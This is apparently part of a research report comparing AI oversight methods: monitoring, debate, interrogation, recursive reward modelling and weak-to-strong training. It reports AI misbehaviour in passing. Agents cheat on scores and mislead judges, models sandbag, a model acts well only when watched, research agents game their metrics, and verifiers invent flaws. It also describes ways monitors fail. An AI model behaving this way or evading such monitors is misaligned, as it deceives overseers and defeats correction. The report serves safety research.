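In most debate experiments, the question is whether an answer is correct, but an overseer of agents needs to know whether they misbehaved. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, compared five monitoring strategies for this purpose, using five models and two types of agent task. The strategies included direct monitoring, in which the model itself judges the agent's transcript, and forms of interrogation and debate.

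No strategy was best in every case. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31, from at most 0.69, with "blind debate", in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the transcript. Direct monitoring was enough for GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weakest monitors, improved less than GPT-4o whatever the strategy. So debate seems to help a monitor that can follow a good argument but struggles to find the problem alone.

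Blind debate did best on average across all five models. One reason may be that, on tasks where agents cheated to get a better score, their reasoning could mislead judges who read it. Similarly, in the July investigation, an AI analyst adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading. Hiding the transcript protects the judge from this but leaves it unable to catch a debater that invents evidence, as Bob did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Using checked quotations, as Khan and colleagues did, would be a sensible compromise.

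The average also obscures GPT-5's result, which matters most for current systems. If GPT-5 already did well by reading transcripts directly, an operator with a stronger model may gain little from also running debates. The study cannot show whether this holds for the models of late 2026, or for agents much more capable than their monitors.

Interrogation lies between monitoring interactions and debate, because the monitor takes part in the exchange but needs no second debater. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) tested monitors that questioned agents about their behaviour while the agents worked. Compared with only leading agents to expect oversight, questioning reduced how often they completed side tasks by 27.2 percentage points when the monitor had the higher general capability score, and by 13.3 points when the agent did. So even a weaker monitor may benefit from asking questions, though the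 agent then knows what the monitor is interested in.

### Which tasks suit each method?

Debate suits hard questions that can be broken down into checkable points, when there is time to argue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a program. One agent says that a function returns the wrong value, the other traces the calculation, and they end up disagreeing about how a software library behaves. The human judge only has to check which version of the library is installed. Engels and colleagues also estimated a higher chance of success for debate than for their other three oversight games, although it was still only about half.

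Monitoring suits long runs where the danger is in what agents do, such as using a stolen password, and where someone may have to intervene within minutes. It also covers harm that nobody thought to ask about. For example, debaters could be entirely honest about whether forty chairs are good value and never mention the missing signature.

An operator can combine the methods by holding debates only about the interactions that the monitor flags. Suppose it flags the chair purchase. One debater argues that the purchasing agents split the invoice to avoid the signature, and another argues that the supplier always bills delivery separately. The first cites two messages from the log showing that the agent handling price quotes asked for a separate bill just after learning that the total was over the limit. The second can still win by finding older invoices that list delivery separately and showing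 that the request made no difference. The reviewer checks a few excerpts instead of reading three transcripts.

In the last section's example, one monitor raised about 10,000 alarms from a million exchanges, and checking them took 209 reviewers. A 900-word debate takes just under four minutes to read, so about 78 reviewers would be enough if they only had to read one debate per alarm. They would sometimes be wrong, but their confidence could help decide which cases need a full investigation. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

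Debate can also help test monitors, because people often disagree about whether a transcript contains a mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used debates involving GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to help establish which written solutions contained errors, then tested models as monitors on those solutions. It excluded the two debating models from the test because they had helped set the standard.

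## How does monitoring compare with recursive reward modelling and other training methods?

Researchers proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, and most other well-known proposals for scalable oversight have the same purpose. Someone judges what a model produces, and training on those judgements changes how the model behaves. Monitoring can find a fault after training has finished, but it doesn't change the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly distinguishes using oversight to produce training signals from a person's decision about whether to accept a finished model's answer.

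### From reward modelling to recursive reward modelling

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a score, or reward, for what it does. Unlike a game, a task such as writing a good novel has no built-in score. In reward modelling, a person judges a sample of the agent's attempts, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, so the person doesn't have to judge every attempt or know how to do the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on this method.

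The agent learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the high score is a mistake. In one experiment with Atari games, researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent on it. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest that people keep judging new attempts throughout training and correct the reward model as the agent finds weaknesses in it. Developers can also train for less time. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

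Reward modelling also needs someone who can judge the attempts. A long fantasy novel takes ten hours or more to read, and an agent might write thousands of drafts during training. Leike and colleagues use this case to explain recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help with the judging:

1. People train assistants on narrow tasks that they can judge unaided. One assistant summarises the plot, another checks consistency, and others check grammar or describe how the characters develop.
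2. The agent writes a draft and the assistants report on it. The consistency checker might point out that a character who dies in chapter 4 speaks in chapter 19.
3. A person reads the reports, looks up the two chapters and scores the draft.
4. The reward model learns from many such scores, and the agent trains on the reward model.
5. The finished agent helps people judge a harder task, such as planning a series of ten novels.

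The procedure relies on evaluating work being easier than producing it. For example, looking up two chapters to check a novel's consistency takes a minute, while writing a consistent novel takes months. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. If an agent answers only "yes" or "no", a person may have to solve the whole problem to check the answer, though asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier.

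The assistants also need to check everything that matters. If none of them looks for plagiarism, the agent could learn to raise its scores by copying other novels. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of checks and another could look for omissions.

They leave open whether mistakes at one level cause larger mistakes at the next. A simple invented model shows what the answer depends on. Let eₖ be the share of wrong judgements at level k, a the new errors that each level adds, and b the strength with which errors carry over from the level below:

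eₖ = a + b × eₖ₋₁

Suppose a is 2% and the first level inherits no errors. If b is 0.5, the error rate rises from 2% to 3% to 3.5% and never exceeds 4%. If b is 1.5, it rises from 2% to 5% to 9.5%, and reaches 26% by the fifth level. Leike and colleagues hope that groups of assistants, or assistants trained to look for errors, could keep b low. The correlated errors that Kim's and Kohli's groups measured suggest that a group of similar models would help less than the same number of models with independent errors.

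### Do AI assistants improve people's judgement?

An AI critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's work, as the assistant does in recursive reward modelling. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's criticisms found more flaws in about the same time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics to review code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' reviews to people's in 63% of cases. The critics sometimes invented bugs, but people working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

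More recent studies are less favourable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple forms of help on people who knew that the model was usually but not always right, and found no overall benefit. They also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work. The evaluators in that work probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

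*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on safety tasks. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on questions such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Some worked unaided, some saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model with reasons, and some worked through subtasks that a model had mostly filled in. The figures are for groups of three people who voted.

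| Share of correct judgements | Unaided | With candidate answers | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe agent plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. This matters for recursive reward modelling because a person who repeats the assistants' mistakes adds nothing to the training signal. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop in corrections.

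Unaided people were still useful, because on 12.7% of all the questions they were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. But nobody always knows this, and Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure. Even with the best selection rule for each, these did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources.

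The kind of help an AI gives seems to affect how appropriately people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A monitor could likewise show a reviewer the two messages behind an alarm before showing a suspicion score.

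Dividing a question into parts may not help people detect deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split questions into subtasks and pass the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on long reading passages and 10 points on fact-finding, but it did not rise on three sets of deception questions, though that result covers only about 30 questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks concerned the topic of a conversation instead of whether the AI was deceiving anyone. The same mistake could happen with the chair purchase. "Are there three quotes?", "Is the price fair?" and "Is this invoice under $10,000?" could all receive reassuring answers without anyone checking for deception.

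### A working recursion in mathematics

Layers of AI judges have worked better where the judges can check each claim. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward of 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. After they added its scores to the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself produced those quality scores, so some of the gain may reflect reports written to satisfy it.

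The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues labelled each new proof by running the verifier on it many times and having the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as graded by human experts.

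This worked because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) makes the same argument for criticism in general and reports supporting experiments with people and AI models. An invalid step in a proof is invalid regardless of who wrote it or why, but whether a request for itemised billing is honest may depend on messages elsewhere.

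### Amplification, step feedback and weak teachers

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among several copies of a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. One copy estimates the cost, another forecasts how many people will travel, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the combined answer, and the improved model provides the copies for the next round. The researchers tested this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. A fixed program did the dividing, so the experiment did not test whether people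 can divide real tasks.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied a version of the idea to whole books, splitting the text in a fixed way. Docent merges many transcripts in a similar way, and both methods can lose details in the same way.

Process supervision gives feedback on each reasoning step, which provides more information than feedback on the final answer alone. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used 800,000 steps labelled by people to train a reward model to estimate the probability that each step in a mathematics solution was correct. The model scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities, so ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 10% gives 0.06. When the model selected from many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and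 mathematics exams, it did so for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

Step feedback can be used for training or monitoring. Lightman and colleagues used the step scores to discard bad solutions. They didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the scores left that model unchanged, as monitoring does. Developers can rarely choose among an agent's finished attempts in this way, because a company can't place a hundred orders for chairs and keep the best one. They could instead stop an agent when a step scores badly, or use the scores as rewards, which would make them a training signal.

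Later work has had difficulty extending step feedback beyond mathematics. DeepSeek dropped it early in developing R1 because, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), general reasoning has no clear unit for a step, steps are hard to judge, and models learn to exploit the scorer. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many designs for step rewards without finding an effective one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so researchers estimate this from the outcome of the run. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the cost of human labels by rewarding a model only for judging final answers correctly, which also improved its judgement of steps. Both approaches need a reliable verdict on the outcome,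 which may not be available in cases like the chair purchase, where the outcome was satisfactory on paper.

Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a strong model trained by a weaker one ends up better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and measured

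gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. That was the typical result on language tasks, and encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers raised it to nearly 80%. Recovery was poor when the task was to learn people's preferences between chatbot answers, which is the task closest to reward modelling. The hope is that the strong model already knows the right answers and the teacher only has to draw them out. The opposite risk is that it learns the teacher's errors, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training for too long on weak labels for that reason.

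AI agents have since recovered much more of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, first spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. However, the agents could check their results against the correct labels as often as they liked, which no supervisor of a superhuman model could do. The student model also had only 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

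### The methods side by side

| Method | What the overseer observes | When | Who judges | What must be true | How it fails | Best current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction monitoring | Messages, actions and any written reasoning | During or after a run | A monitor, with people checking alarms | The record is complete and legible, and the monitor is reliable and affordable | Unseen channels, hidden plans, shared blind spots, false alarms | Hall and Thompson's best auditors caught about 80% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate |
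| Recursive reward modelling | Finished work and assistants' reports on it | During training | People helped by AI assistants | Evaluation is easier than production, and the checks cover everything important | Agents exploit gaps, and errors may grow at each level | Layered judges worked for proofs in Shao and colleagues' study, but help for people has had mixed results |
| Iterated amplification | Answers to subquestions | During training | A person who combines the answers | People can divide the task into easier questions | Nobody sees a problem that appears only in the whole | Algorithmic puzzles and book summaries |
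| Step feedback | Each reasoning step | During training, or when choosing an output | People or a trained scorer | Someone can tell whether a step is right | Convincing wrong steps, and harm made up of acceptable steps | 72.9% on exams, against 63.8% with feedback on answers, in Lightman and colleagues' test |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model's labels | During training | The weaker model | The strong model already has the knowledge | The student copies its teacher's errors | 97% of the gap recovered in a small model, with no clear gain in a production model |

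The evidence column cannot be used to rank the methods, because most of the training results concern correct answers, while the monitoring result concerns misbehaviour.

### Would good training make monitoring unnecessary?

Suppose a badly trained agent does harm in 10,000 of a million exchanges, a well-trained agent does harm in ten, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful exchanges.

| Safeguards | Harmful exchanges | Harmful exchanges nobody catches |
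|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 10,000 | 500 |
| Good training only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 0.5 |

Training prevents harm instead of detecting it, and it works in places that no monitor covers. It also makes monitoring seem less worthwhile, because it makes harm so rare that nearly all the alarms are false. There is some evidence that training works. The test version of Claude Mythos 5.2 usually refused to try to escape its sandbox, even with its safeguards turned off. Training may also get cheaper. Anthropic has had Claude train other models, without human direction, to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and sycophancy.

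But a developer has to verify that the harm rate is ten in a million. Benchmarks cover only the failures that someone thought to test, and a model can behave well mainly when it expects to be observed. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on signs of oversight. Such a model would score well throughout training and testing, then act differently in deployment. Monitoring it in deployment is the most direct way to detect the difference.

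Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that training also needs monitoring. On the mathematics problems, their agents discovered that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. The scores alone would have looked like progress in alignment research, so people had to check how the agents got them.

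### Could monitoring replace oversight during training?

The best argument for relying on monitors is that they can work even when training has failed. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't retrain it, but it can read the transcripts, hold back risky actions, and add a check within a day of discovering a new trick. It also only needs to recognise enough of the bad behaviour, rather than describe good behaviour completely. Overman and Bayati's method can restrain a misbehaving agent without retraining it.

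In the invented example, though, monitoring alone lets through fifty times as much harm as good training alone. With a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would also raise about 19,400 alarms, half of them real. Checking them at ten minutes each would occupy about 400 reviewers. Few organisations would tolerate an agent that was interrupted so often. When OpenAI required approval for actions outside its coding agent's sandbox, the delays frustrated users, and some turned the restrictions off. A sizable minority of its internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything.

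Monitoring also depends on training because most of the monitors are AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the July transcripts and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in them. Better training, perhaps with a meta-verifier that penalises invented or missing findings, is one of the few ways to correct this. An operator who gave up on oversight during training would have no good reason to trust the monitor either.

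### How the methods combine

Assistants trained by recursive reward modelling could later work as monitors. The assistant that checks a novel for contradictions has learned to compare a claim with an earlier passage, so with further training on business records, it could compare the $18 million in the loan example with the applicant's accounts. The plot summariser could condense a week of messages into a page for a reviewer. People would already have judged these assistants' work many times, so their error rates would be better known than those of a new monitor.

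The agent has trained on the same assistants' verdicts, so any harm that remains after training is likely to be the kind they overlook. In the invented example, they might catch only three of the ten remaining harmful exchanges instead of nine or ten. An operator would want at least one monitor that had no part in training, preferably one that uses different evidence, such as bank records or activation probes. Unaided people are worth keeping for the same reason. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two AI models.

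*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an early combination of this kind. A model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help, as in iterated amplification. Whenever the model changes, the person uses that help to inspect it. The inspection can catch problems that imitation introduced, provided that the model helps honestly.

OpenAI already uses a trained critic in a similar role. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents the company's automated code reviewer as a monitor of outputs that works alongside honesty training and the monitoring of reasoning, actions and activations. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that it reviews every code change proposed at the company and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer does much better when it can read the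 whole codebase than when it sees only the changed lines. The reviewer and the coding agent are the same Codex model, so they may share blind spots, and positive reactions don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz also warned that developers may come to rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks.
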